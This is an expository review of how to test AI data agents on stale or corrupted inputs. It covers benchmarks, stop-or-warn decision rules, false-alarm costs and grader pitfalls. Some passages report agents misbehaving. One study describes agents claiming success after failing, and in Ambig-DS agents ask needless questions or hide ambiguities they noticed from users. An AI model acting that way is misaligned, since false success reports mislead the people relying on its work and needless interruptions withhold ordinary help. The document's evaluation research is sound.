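All of these standards assume the agent had some chance of noticing the fault. Suppose a buyer asks an agent how many units of a product to order, and the purchasing system gives the agent a unit cost of $6. The supplier cut the cost to $4 four months ago, but nobody updated the record. An agent that sees only the $6 figure can't know the figure is out of date. If the agent also sees the date of the last update and ignores it, it is partly responsible for the mistake. A tester who records only the wrong order can't tell these two cases apart.

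When a fault appears nowhere in what the agent can read, the test evaluates the system that supplied the data, not the agent's judgement. Such a test can still be useful.

### A stale cost in an order

Besanson built SARC-DQ, a set of automatic data checks that run before an agent acts, and GIGO-Bench, a benchmark for testing those checks. Both separate a record's values, such as a price or a quantity, from its metadata, such as its date, origin and version. In the main experiments, an agent sees the values but not the metadata, and must order stock before it knows the demand.

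An illustrative order shows how a stale cost turns into a loss. A product sells for $10 and costs $4, unsold units are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the agent orders *q* units, the chance of selling the last one is 1 − *q*/100. Another unit is worth ordering as long as 10 × (1 − *q*/100) is more than 4, so the best order is 60. With a stale cost of $6, the same rule gives 40. The expected profit at the true cost is

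10(*q* − *q*²/200) − 4*q*

The expected profit is $180 for an order of 60 and $160 for an order of 40. The agent applies the rule correctly but still loses $20, or 11% of the expected profit.

Using the stale price doesn't always reduce earnings. If demand is 80, the smaller order earns $120 less than the larger one, but if demand is 30, it earns $80 more because fewer units go unsold. The smaller order does worse only when demand is above 48, which happens 52% of the time. Besanson counts an order as a material error if, at the actual demand, it costs at least 0.5% more than the order the same agent would have placed with the true price. An agent that trusted every stale price would therefore still have a material error rate well below 100%.

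A poor agent can also look safe. An agent that ignored the cost and always ordered 50 units would have an expected profit of $175 whether the record said $4 or $6, so the stale cost would do no harm. Besanson calls this the "incompetence shield". In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 5 barely responded to the price when it had no ordering rule, and the stale price caused no material errors. With the rule, it made material errors in 42% of cases, close to the 43% for a formula that always uses the price it receives.

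### Four models with the same blind spot

Besanson then ran the task on four Claude models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The most expensive costs about 15 times as much to run as the cheapest. For faults that were supposed to be visible only in the metadata, Haiku made material errors in 60% of cases and Fable in 62%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +8 percentage points, so the two models may be equally vulnerable. No model gave an explicit warning, and expressions of doubt in the transcripts did not distinguish faulty cases from sound ones. Besanson concludes that greater capability does not make a model more skeptical.

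The experiment can't support such a broad conclusion, because the testers withheld the metadata from every model, so better models had no more information than weaker ones. Besanson's formula predicts the error rate from the true price, the displayed price and the demand, without any information about the model, and its predictions were off by only 1.5 percentage points on average. The flat result therefore follows largely from the design, provided that every model can apply the ordering rule. Elsewhere, Besanson makes the narrower claim that a larger model can't recover metadata it never received.

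The lack of warnings is just as hard to interpret. If stale and current prices look alike, an agent that flagged 30% of the stale ones would also flag roughly 30% of the current ones, so its detection rate would about equal its false-alarm rate. An agent could reasonably point out that the price has no date, but the price has no date in the clean control either.

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) offers a way to trace such errors to the data supply. The benchmark simulates a company's software licences and records every change. It classifies a wrong answer as a freshness error if the answer was right when the system last updated the data, and as a reasoning error if it was wrong then too. Suppose a price was $100 at Monday's update and rose to $120 on Tuesday. On Wednesday, an answer of $100 would be a freshness error, and an answer of $90 would be a reasoning error.

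The same model was asked 180 questions with data first copied 28 days earlier. It made four freshness errors with scheduled updates and 45 without them. This method identifies where a wrong value came from, but a tester would still need to know whether the agent could see how old the value was.

### What the two kinds of check caught

GIGO-Bench has eight classes of fault. Besanson labelled each beforehand according to whether the evidence should be in the values or only in the metadata, then compared a checker that reads only values with an automatic check that also uses metadata. Each percentage comes from 100 faulty cases:

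| Fault | Expected evidence | Values only | Metadata check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated record | Metadata | 0% | 100% |
| Record replaced by a newer version | Metadata | 100% | 100% |
| Unit changed without notice | Metadata | 0% | 0% |
| Plausible but wrong extreme value | Metadata | 0% | 0% |
| Changed table structure | Values | 0% | 100% |
| Missing required field | Values | 72% | 100% |
| Two sources that contradict each other | Values | 100% | 100% |
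| Duplicate supplier with conflicting terms | Values | 0% | 0% |

Two of the labels for whether a fault was visible proved wrong. The checker that read only values found every replaced record, because the newer version was also present and contradicted it. It missed every change in table structure, which had been labelled visible, because it did not run the right test. Whether a fault is visible therefore depends on the type of fault, what else the reader receives, and which checks it makes.

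Both checkers missed the silent unit change and the plausible outlier, and Besanson acknowledges these gaps. The results also show a 0% detection rate for both on duplicate suppliers, although another table in the paper lists that fault as visible to the values-only checker.

The replaced records also make the four-model result harder to interpret, because they belonged to the group labelled as visible only in metadata. If the ordering agents received both versions, they could have noticed the contradiction, and failing to report it would count against their judgement. The pooled figures do not separate these records from cases where the agents could not have seen the fault.

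The metadata check replaces a bad value with one from a trusted store. For outdated records, this cut the average loss from $134 to about zero, though the $134 estimate is uncertain enough that the true loss could have been zero. Across all eight classes combined, the check recovered none of the loss, mainly because unit changes accounted for 83% of the recoverable loss. A system can therefore have access to metadata and still lack the rule it needs.

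The figures above come from live runs, but GIGO-Bench also includes a reference matrix of simulated results for 192 combinations of fault class, fault rate and way of handling faults. A deterministic program produced them so that users could check that the software works, and Besanson says they are not evidence about real models. The paper's second task, about promotional offers, is also a calculation without a live model, so the check's complete recovery of the losses there does not measure an agent's performance.

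### Tests that show the agent the metadata

Other researchers have tested what models do when the dates are visible. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 an outdated item and a current one that conflicted, with and without labels showing each item's date and source:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy without labels | Accuracy with labels |
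|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 49% | 79% |
| 1.7 billion | 43% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 37% | 90% |
| 8 billion | 41% | 95% |

The labels helped every model, especially the two larger ones. These models are all small, so the results don't predict how Claude models would behave, but they suggest that capability can matter once the evidence is visible. The larger models were also easier to fool with false dates. When the testers made the outdated item look newest and most plausible, the largest model followed it every time, while the smallest followed it 63% of the time.

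*Knowing the Store* (2026) scores visible and invisible faults separately. In its test store, 104 records showed that older information was no longer valid. The metadata flagged 82 of these. The other 22 looked like ordinary active records, so no rule based on the metadata could have caught them. With a flagged record in view, the smallest model gave the outdated value in none of the 82 cases by the study's main measure, and in 11 by another.

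A model may also see metadata without using them. In *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini received facts with dates, confidence scores and sources. Its written reasoning mentioned dates in 50% of answers, confidence scores in 14% and sources in none. When told to use all three, the model mentioned confidence scores in 70% of answers but sources in only 3%.

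Using more metadata also made the answers worse. On a test about facts that change over time, the instruction lowered the model's score by 19 points. For example, when asked which team the American footballer Peyton Manning played for in 2012, the model chose his old team because that record had a higher confidence score, even though the dates pointed to his new one. A tester should therefore give the agent separate scores for consulting the metadata and for answering correctly.

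*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether agents know when information needs refreshing. Eighteen models had to decide whether to reuse an earlier tool result or fetch a new one. The researchers scored these decisions against those of human annotators, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps and no more than 65% with them. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect. The models are now old, but the design is useful because the timestamps were clearly visible and the researchers used only cases where the annotators clearly favoured one choice.

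### Whether the agent goes to look

The date or the newer version is often in a separate file or record that the agent must choose to open. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this by giving agents six short notes about a business and letting them check the source records of only two. One note warned against repeating a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. An agent that checked the note's source would also see the newer record.

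The agents could use the evidence well, but they rarely looked for it. In the main experiment, six models checked the source of this note in about 20% of runs, below the 33% expected by chance. When the note was outdated, their decisions followed it in 77% of runs. But in all 32 runs where the agent chose to check it, the decision matched the newer record. When the tester used one of the two checks on this note, 145 out of 150 decisions matched the newer record, up from 34.

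Showing the date of the latest record beside each note had no measurable effect. A more specific instruction, to prioritise notes that limit one of the possible actions, raised the number of decisions that matched the newer record from 16 to all 150 in a version with three such notes. The limit of two checks contributed to the problem, since agents reached the critical record in 89% of runs when they could check four notes.

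Data-analysis agents often open the documentation. *LongDA* (2026) requires agents to look up the meaning of survey columns in long codebooks, which explain how a data set is coded. In one run, GPT-5 searched these codebooks and found the right weights for a question about body mass. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), 94% of agents inspected the data or its codebook in the first tenth of their analysis, though the prompt partly encouraged this. An agent needs the codebook to understand a column called "BMXBMI", but it has no such reason to look further when a price is stale.

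### Conditions for a fair planted fault

A missed fault can count against an agent's judgement only if the fault reached the agent. ToxicBench checks this by recording whether each altered output was delivered. If an agent never opens a damaged file, it may have searched poorly, but the result doesn't show how it handles damaged data.

The agent must also be able to recognise the fault from evidence it can access. That evidence may be in another file, as long as the tester can say where it is and the agent can open it. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into a simulated company. In its example, a coffee shop starts recording customers' milk choices on day 3, so earlier sales have blanks in that column and a memo explains the change. A hidden log records every event, but the benchmark keeps a question only if the agent can answer it from the tables, documents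 and data catalogue. SleuthBench's validator makes a similar check for patterns within a single table.

The fault must also change the conclusion. In the ordering example, a stale cost of $4.05 would change the best order from 60 units to 59.5, so an agent that ignored the fault would lose almost nothing. For questions that combine several complications, Zhang and colleagues remove each one in turn and confirm that it affects the result.

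Finally, the tester needs an agreed correct response. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) left outdated and conflicting tables out of its simulated food-delivery company because choosing correctly between them would depend on unwritten conventions. Leaving them out made the answers clear, but the consultants who helped design the data called it the biggest difference from their customers' systems. *SynthCorp* keeps old copies of tables and supplies evidence about which one is authoritative. For a stale price, the tester would have to decide beforehand whether the agent should ask for a current price, order with a warning or decline to order.

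A hidden stale price in Besanson's task fails the second condition for the ordering agent but meets it for the metadata check, which can read the date. The same fault can therefore fairly test one part of a system but not another. To test the agent, Besanson could repeat the task with the date beside the price, and again with the date in a separate record that the agent can open. Errors in the first version would show how well the agent uses a date it has seen, and transcripts of the second would show whether it looks for one.

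## When should the agent stop, and what do false alarms cost?

The three main responses to bad data are to stop, to repair the data and note the repair, and to deliver the result with a warning. Each has a good case for it.

Stopping makes most sense when the result leads straight to an action. A warning protects the user only if somebody reads it in time, and the next program in GenoMAS could run without reading the agent's note about the labels it had invented. The grading rules of *AgentAbstain* don't count an agent as having stopped if it takes a consequential action and adds a warning afterwards.

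If the flaws are minor, such as twelve missing prices in a large sales table, the agent can reasonably repair the data and add a note. The user gets a total and, if the note lists every change, can reverse any that look wrong.

The argument for delivering the result with a warning is that users often know things the agent doesn't. For example, a run of zero prices may look like an error but be correct because the shop gave away free samples that week. If so, repairing the zeros would replace correct values with invented ones, and stopping would delay a valid result. A warning leaves the data unchanged and lets the user decide what to do.

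### A rule for stopping

The choice depends on how likely the data are to be invalid and what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the data are invalid, *C*_stop the cost of stopping when the data were sound, and *C*_wrong the cost of delivering a wrong result. An agent that stops has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_stop, and one that carries on has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_wrong. Stopping is cheaper when

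*p* > *C*_stop / (*C*_stop + *C*_wrong)

Suppose a needless stop wastes one hour of an analyst's time and a wrong result wastes 20. The agent should then stop whenever the probability that the data are invalid exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%, even though the data are probably fine. If both mistakes waste the same amount of time, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong result wastes 200 hours, it is about 0.5%. The same doubt about a file can therefore justify stopping a hospital's analysis but not a shop's weekly sales chart.

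The rule assumes that stopping loses no time when the data are invalid. If a stop loses an hour whether or not the data are valid, the threshold becomes *C*_stop / *C*_wrong, or 5%, which is almost the same as before.

The agent can also deliver its result with a warning. Suppose that checking a warning about sound data takes a tenth of an hour, and that warned readers catch half of the wrong results. The expected loss from delivering with a warning is then 0.1 × (1 − *p*) + 10*p* hours. The agent should deliver without comment if *p* is below about 1%, warn if it is between 1% and 8%, and stop above that. If readers caught 90% of the wrong results, the agent shouldn't stop until *p* reached 31%. Much of the disagreement over whether to stop or warn is therefore about how carefully people read warnings.

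If the agent repairs the data, *p* becomes the probability that the result is still wrong after the repair. This may be close to zero if other columns determine the missing value. But in Zhang, Fan and colleagues' test, GPT-5 Mini got 42% of the answers wrong even when the faulty cells were marked. With costs of 1 and 20, an agent with that error rate should stop or ask for help.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

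A high detection rate doesn't mean that most warnings are right. Suppose 5% of an agent's input files are bad, and the agent warns about 90% of the bad files and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 files:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad files | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Sound files | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Only 45 of the 140 warnings (32%) are correct. In a test with equal numbers of bad and sound files, 90% of the same agent's warnings would be correct, and in a test with no sound files, all of them would be. Testers therefore need to include sound files to measure the false-alarm rate, and they need an estimate of how common bad files are in practice to work out what share of warnings will be correct.

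An agent with so many false alarms can still be useful. If it stops at every warning, it loses 95 hours to needless stops at one hour each and 100 hours to five missed bad files at 20 hours each, for a total of 195 hours. An agent that never stopped would lose 1,000 hours. But if a wrong result wastes only two hours, the totals are 105 and 100 hours, and the agent would do slightly better without its warnings. The decision rule gives the same result, since the threshold for stopping is now 33% and a file that triggers a warning has only a 32% chance of being bad.

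Reducing the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would make 83% of the warnings correct. Users might also keep reading the warnings, because they may start to ignore them all when two in three are false.

### What the benchmarks measure on clean data

Most of the benchmarks in this field don't measure false alarms. Chen and Arifuzzaman count only real hazards in their reporting rates, so an agent could also report imaginary ones without lowering its rate. They leave measuring how often an agent is right to call in a person to future work. ToxicBench, the test in *When Tools Silently Lie*, includes clean runs but counts anomaly reports only in runs where an altered output reached the agent. *SleuthBench* has no clean tables, and RADAR's clean tables can reveal needless cleaning but not needless warnings.

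A few studies do measure false alarms. In Kraishan's study, models objected to the result in 27% of sound runs. Besanson measured how often each checking method blocked a sound order, and predicted that the metadata check would balance losses and needless blocks better than the alternatives. Every method had a false-block rate of 0%, so the experiment couldn't show a trade-off between preventing losses and blocking sound orders.

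*A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested a related skill, checking database queries for faults. DeepSeek-R1 70B flagged 47% of correct queries as defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 33%, and o3-mini flagged none. But the test used only 15 queries, and the differences between these older models were not statistically significant.

The best evidence on data-science agents is about needless questions. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) paired clear tasks with ambiguous versions of them. In one clear task, an agent had to predict the number of bike rentals, which was stored in a column called "count". The ambiguous version renamed this column "val_1", added a plausible alternative called "val_2", and asked the agent to "predict value".

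Five models chose the wrong column in 39–63% of the ambiguous tasks when they weren't invited to ask questions. When each agent could ask one question before starting, GPT-5.4's average score rose from 0.32 to 0.52, compared with 0.61 on the clear versions.

The researchers also gave the agents two different instructions. One said only that the agent could ask a question. The stricter one told it to ask only if the task and data didn't settle the matter, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. These are the shares of tasks in which each agent asked:

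| Model | Ambiguous, permissive | Clear, permissive | Ambiguous, strict | Clear, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 51% | 94% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 88% | 96% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% | 98% | 51% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 65% | 33% | 4% |

The strict instruction helped Gemini 3.1 Pro distinguish between the two kinds of task. GPT-5.4 asked 61 percentage points less often on both kinds, so the instruction made it no better at recognising when to ask. In a second set of tasks, the researchers hid how they would score the predictions. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.4 never asked about this and Haiku asked in 5% of cases.

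Many of the needless questions were trivial. On the clear tasks in the first set, 88% of Haiku's needless questions were about style. However, the ambiguity in this experiment was mostly in the request, and the data were not corrupted. The agents also got immediate, truthful answers, which a busy colleague might not provide. The experiment shows that agents can interrupt far too often, but it didn't measure a false-alarm rate for damaged files.

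### Rejecting an operation before it reaches the user

The *Fail Loudly* runtime is a less disruptive way to stop an agent. This layer of software sits between the agent and its data, and it can reject a single step and let the agent try again without interrupting the user.

The agent uses eight kinds of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column, running a query and submitting an answer. For each operation, the agent names the inputs and the runtime records the output. Before a query runs, the runtime compares it with these records.

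Suppose the agent wants to select the rows where the country is "United States". If it has already listed every value in that column and found only "USA" and "Canada", the runtime rejects the query and returns the two values. If the agent has seen only a preview, the runtime lets the query through, because "United States" might appear further down. Let *d* be the number of different values in the column, τ the longest list that the runtime will produce, and *L* the list that the agent received. The list counts as complete only if

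0 < *d* ≤ τ and |*L*| = |set(*L*)| = *d*

Here |*L*| is the length of the list and |set(*L*)| is the number of distinct values in it. The condition means that the list contains every value exactly once.

Another check covers joins, which combine rows from two tables. In one task, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. An earlier agent had joined them without specifying which rows belonged together, producing a normal-looking table of 25 rows. The runtime rejects such a join until the agent supplies a matching rule, in this case the rank.

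When the evidence is weaker, the runtime gives advice instead. If a query runs but returns no rows, the runtime shows the agent the values involved and lets it decide, since an empty result can be correct. The runtime can also use a language model to repair a query that crashed, but it rejects the repair if the new query draws on different data sources.

The paper compares the runtime with DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own plan, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A silent error is a run that scored zero because it delivered an incorrect result that looked normal, without reporting a failure. These errors include selecting the wrong data, combining tables incorrectly and making up values. Runs that earned partial credit don't count, so the figures may omit some smaller errors.

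Silent errors fell from 405 with DS-STAR to 289 with the runtime, and undelivered results fell from 84 to 24. More caution alone would have reduced the number of results delivered. Both kinds of failure became rarer partly because a rejected step takes only a few seconds. If a needless rejection wastes 0.05 hours instead of one hour, the threshold in the decision rule drops from 4.8% to about 0.25%. On KramaBench, the runtime also cost less than DS-STAR and took 89 seconds per task compared with 307.

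The checks account for only part of the difference, because the runtime also helps the agent find and inspect files. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 without the checks, feedback and repairs, and to 409 without the help exploring files.

The runtime was much better at catching mechanical mistakes than poor choices of data. Among delivered results, errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but errors in choosing what to analyse fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Of the remaining failures, counting both silent errors and undelivered results, 92% were silent, compared with 83% for DS-STAR, so users seldom learn of an error even though the runtime alerts the agent to more of them.

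The paper reports no rate of wrongly rejected operations. On the 72 easy tasks in DABStep, a benchmark of financial questions, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 80.6%. The runtime may have interfered needlessly, but the difference is only four tasks, so it could also be chance. The benchmarks are ordinary analysis tasks without deliberately planted faults, so the 289 silent errors can't show how the runtime would handle a corrupted file.

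### What each kind of grader misses

To count warnings, stops and wrong answers, a tester needs a reliable way to recognise them. For the chain of shops whose March table lacks one branch's prices, the agent might reply, "Sales were £2.4 million. I found no missing prices." The total is correct for the other branches, but the agent never checked for blanks.

An exact-match check on the final answer can pass a reply that rests on a faulty calculation. For example, a query might include trial accounts that the user wanted to exclude but still return the right region. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, measured how often this happens. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions under each of three prompts, checking its answers and comparing its queries with reference queries.

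Haiku answered 20, 22 and 24 questions correctly under the three prompts, but the calculation failed the check in 11, 13 and 11 of those cases (46–59%). A correct answer from a calculation that fails the check can become wrong when the data change.

These percentages come from very few correct answers. With the simplest prompt, the check approved 39 calculations, but only nine led to a correct answer. Some of the other 30 may reflect ambiguous questions or disputed reference answers, but an approved calculation doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so it is safer to check both the calculation and the answer than to rely on either alone.

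Exact matching can also give an agent credit for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that includes deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. A test of corrupted files would have the same flaw if it treated every missing result as a decision to stop. The grading rules in *AgentAbstain* therefore exclude system errors, such as an agent reaching its usage limit.

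A keyword search for "missing prices" also passes the reply about March sales, although the agent wrote that no prices were missing. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking for negations and for agents that list every possible answer. Keyword searches can also miss genuine warnings, as ToxicBench's scoring program did in one set of transcripts.

A language model used as a judge can interpret a negation correctly but may accept the agent's account of its own work as true. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that claimed success after failing. On one set of tasks, judges treated confident wording as evidence that the agent had finished. On another, long, complex sequences of actions swayed them. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, o4-mini's judgments matched the consensus of human raters 86% of the time. A judge with a 14% error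 rate can't reliably measure a 5% false-alarm rate.

People who read the full transcript can see that the agent never looked for blanks, and ToxicBench's two readers agreed on every verdict. But reading is slow, and even a careful reader can miss an error in a coherent analysis. *VADE* (2026) compared two ways of finding defects in the reference answers for a set of tasks. In one, a second worker solved the task from the evidence without seeing the reference answer. In the other, an inspector read the reference answer. The inspector found only 57% of the defects that the first method had revealed, and missed 32% entirely. Most of the missed defects were serious enough to change the main conclusion.

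The inspector usually missed cases where the evidence supported another reasonable answer. Each step of the written analysis made sense, so nothing prompted the inspector to look for an alternative. The comparison includes only defects that the second worker exposed, so it doesn't show which defects independent solutions miss. It still suggests that testers should have someone solve a sample of tasks from scratch instead of only reading what the agent did.

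Testers should also check their own scoring code. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), the developers of ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data tasks, confirmed 12 defects. Some made a task impossible, and others caused the scoring to reject correct solutions.

### How many runs are enough

Small tests leave wide margins of error. For a rate *p̂* observed in *n* independent runs, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range in which the true rate plausibly lies, is

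(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

BioAgent Bench's seven detections in ten runs give an interval of about 40% to 89%. The agent may notice fewer than half of such faults or almost all of them. More runs narrow the range, but slowly:

| Faults detected | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| 28 of 40 | 70% | 55–82% |
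| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–78% |
| 280 of 400 | 70% | 65–74% |

Low false-alarm rates are especially hard to establish. If an agent raises no false alarms in 15 clean runs, its true rate could still be as high as 20%. A tester needs 73 clean runs without a false alarm to lower that upper limit to 5%, and 381 to lower it to 1%.

These figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one task tend to have similar results. With *m* runs per task and a correlation of ρ between them, *n* runs provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, if ρ is 0.5, 50 runs split evenly across ten tasks provide about as much information as 17 independent runs. Adding tasks therefore usually helps more than repeating the same ones.

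Small samples can also mislead testers who are adjusting a prompt. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, Shrestha (2026) asked a model to identify matching product listings. Adding examples to the prompt seemed to help on a small sample, but on all 2,194 pairs it lowered the F1 score from 0.948 to 0.914.

Planning many runs doesn't help if the software fails to record them. In one of Besanson's early experiments, the program reported support for the hypothesis after scoring only five of 100 pairs, because most of the model's replies ended before the decision. Besanson then treated any experiment with fewer than 80 scored pairs as invalid.

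### A minimal sound test

A basic test can use the same table with faults of increasing severity. For the March sales task, suppose the chain has ten branches and the tester knows which prices an agent could recover from other columns:

| Version | Warning expected | Right action | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Carry on | Full total |
| Twelve recoverable prices blank | Short note | Repair | Full total |
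| One branch's prices lost | Yes | Leave the branch out | Total labelled as covering nine branches |
| All prices lost | Yes | Stop | No total, with the reason |

In this design, whether the agent should stop, repair the data or give a warning depends on the version. An agent that always stops fails the first three versions, and one that never stops fails the last. The tester should also run dummy programs that always stop, never stop or return nothing, and fix the scoring if any of them scores well.

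Each version needs repeated runs. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) used a similar design for multiple-choice questions, with the right answer present in one version and absent in the other. Eight models answered each version three times, so the researchers could measure both needless refusals and unsupported answers. Running 40 data tasks in four versions, three times each, would take 480 runs per agent. The 120 clean runs would give a rough false-alarm rate, though they would cover only 40 tasks.

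The instructions should allow the agent to stop and explain why, without hinting that the data is faulty. The tester should record stops caused by crashes or usage limits separately from deliberate ones.

Three separate counts are then necessary:

- **Warning:** whether the final response names the actual fault. On clean data, the tester counts any warning and how many problems it lists. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests a system for finding errors in optimisation models, reports both figures because two systems can raise false alarms equally often but differ in how many false problems they list.
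- **Action:** whether the transcript shows that the agent stopped, repaired the data, left some out or carried on unchanged.
- **Final answer:** whether the result is right for that version of the table.

Agents can note an ambiguity far more often than they invite the user to resolve it. In *Ambig-DS*, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the ambiguity at some point in 64% of its runs on the renamed-column tasks, but none of its final answers invited the user to change its choice. Stoisser and colleagues found this only because they examined the transcript and the final answer separately.

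Testers should also report results for each type of fault, because an overall average can make an agent look mediocre at everything when it catches some types and misses others. Chen and Arifuzzaman found that Haiku missed only one of 19 hazards involving units but all 18 involving a mismatch between the data and their documentation.

Users can combine the counts with their own costs. If a share π of files is bad, the agent delivers wrong results on a share *m* of those and stops needlessly on a share *f* of the sound ones, the expected cost per file is

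π × *m* × *C*_wrong + (1 − π) × *f* × *C*_stop

Suppose 5% of files are bad. A cautious agent delivers wrong results on 10% of the bad files and stops needlessly on 10% of the sound ones, while a second agent delivers wrong results on 30% of the bad files and stops needlessly on 1% of the sound ones. If each wrong result wastes 20 hours and each needless stop wastes one, the cautious agent wastes 195 hours per 1,000 files and the second about 310. If a wrong result wastes only two hours, the cautious agent wastes more time than the second, 105 hours compared with about 40.
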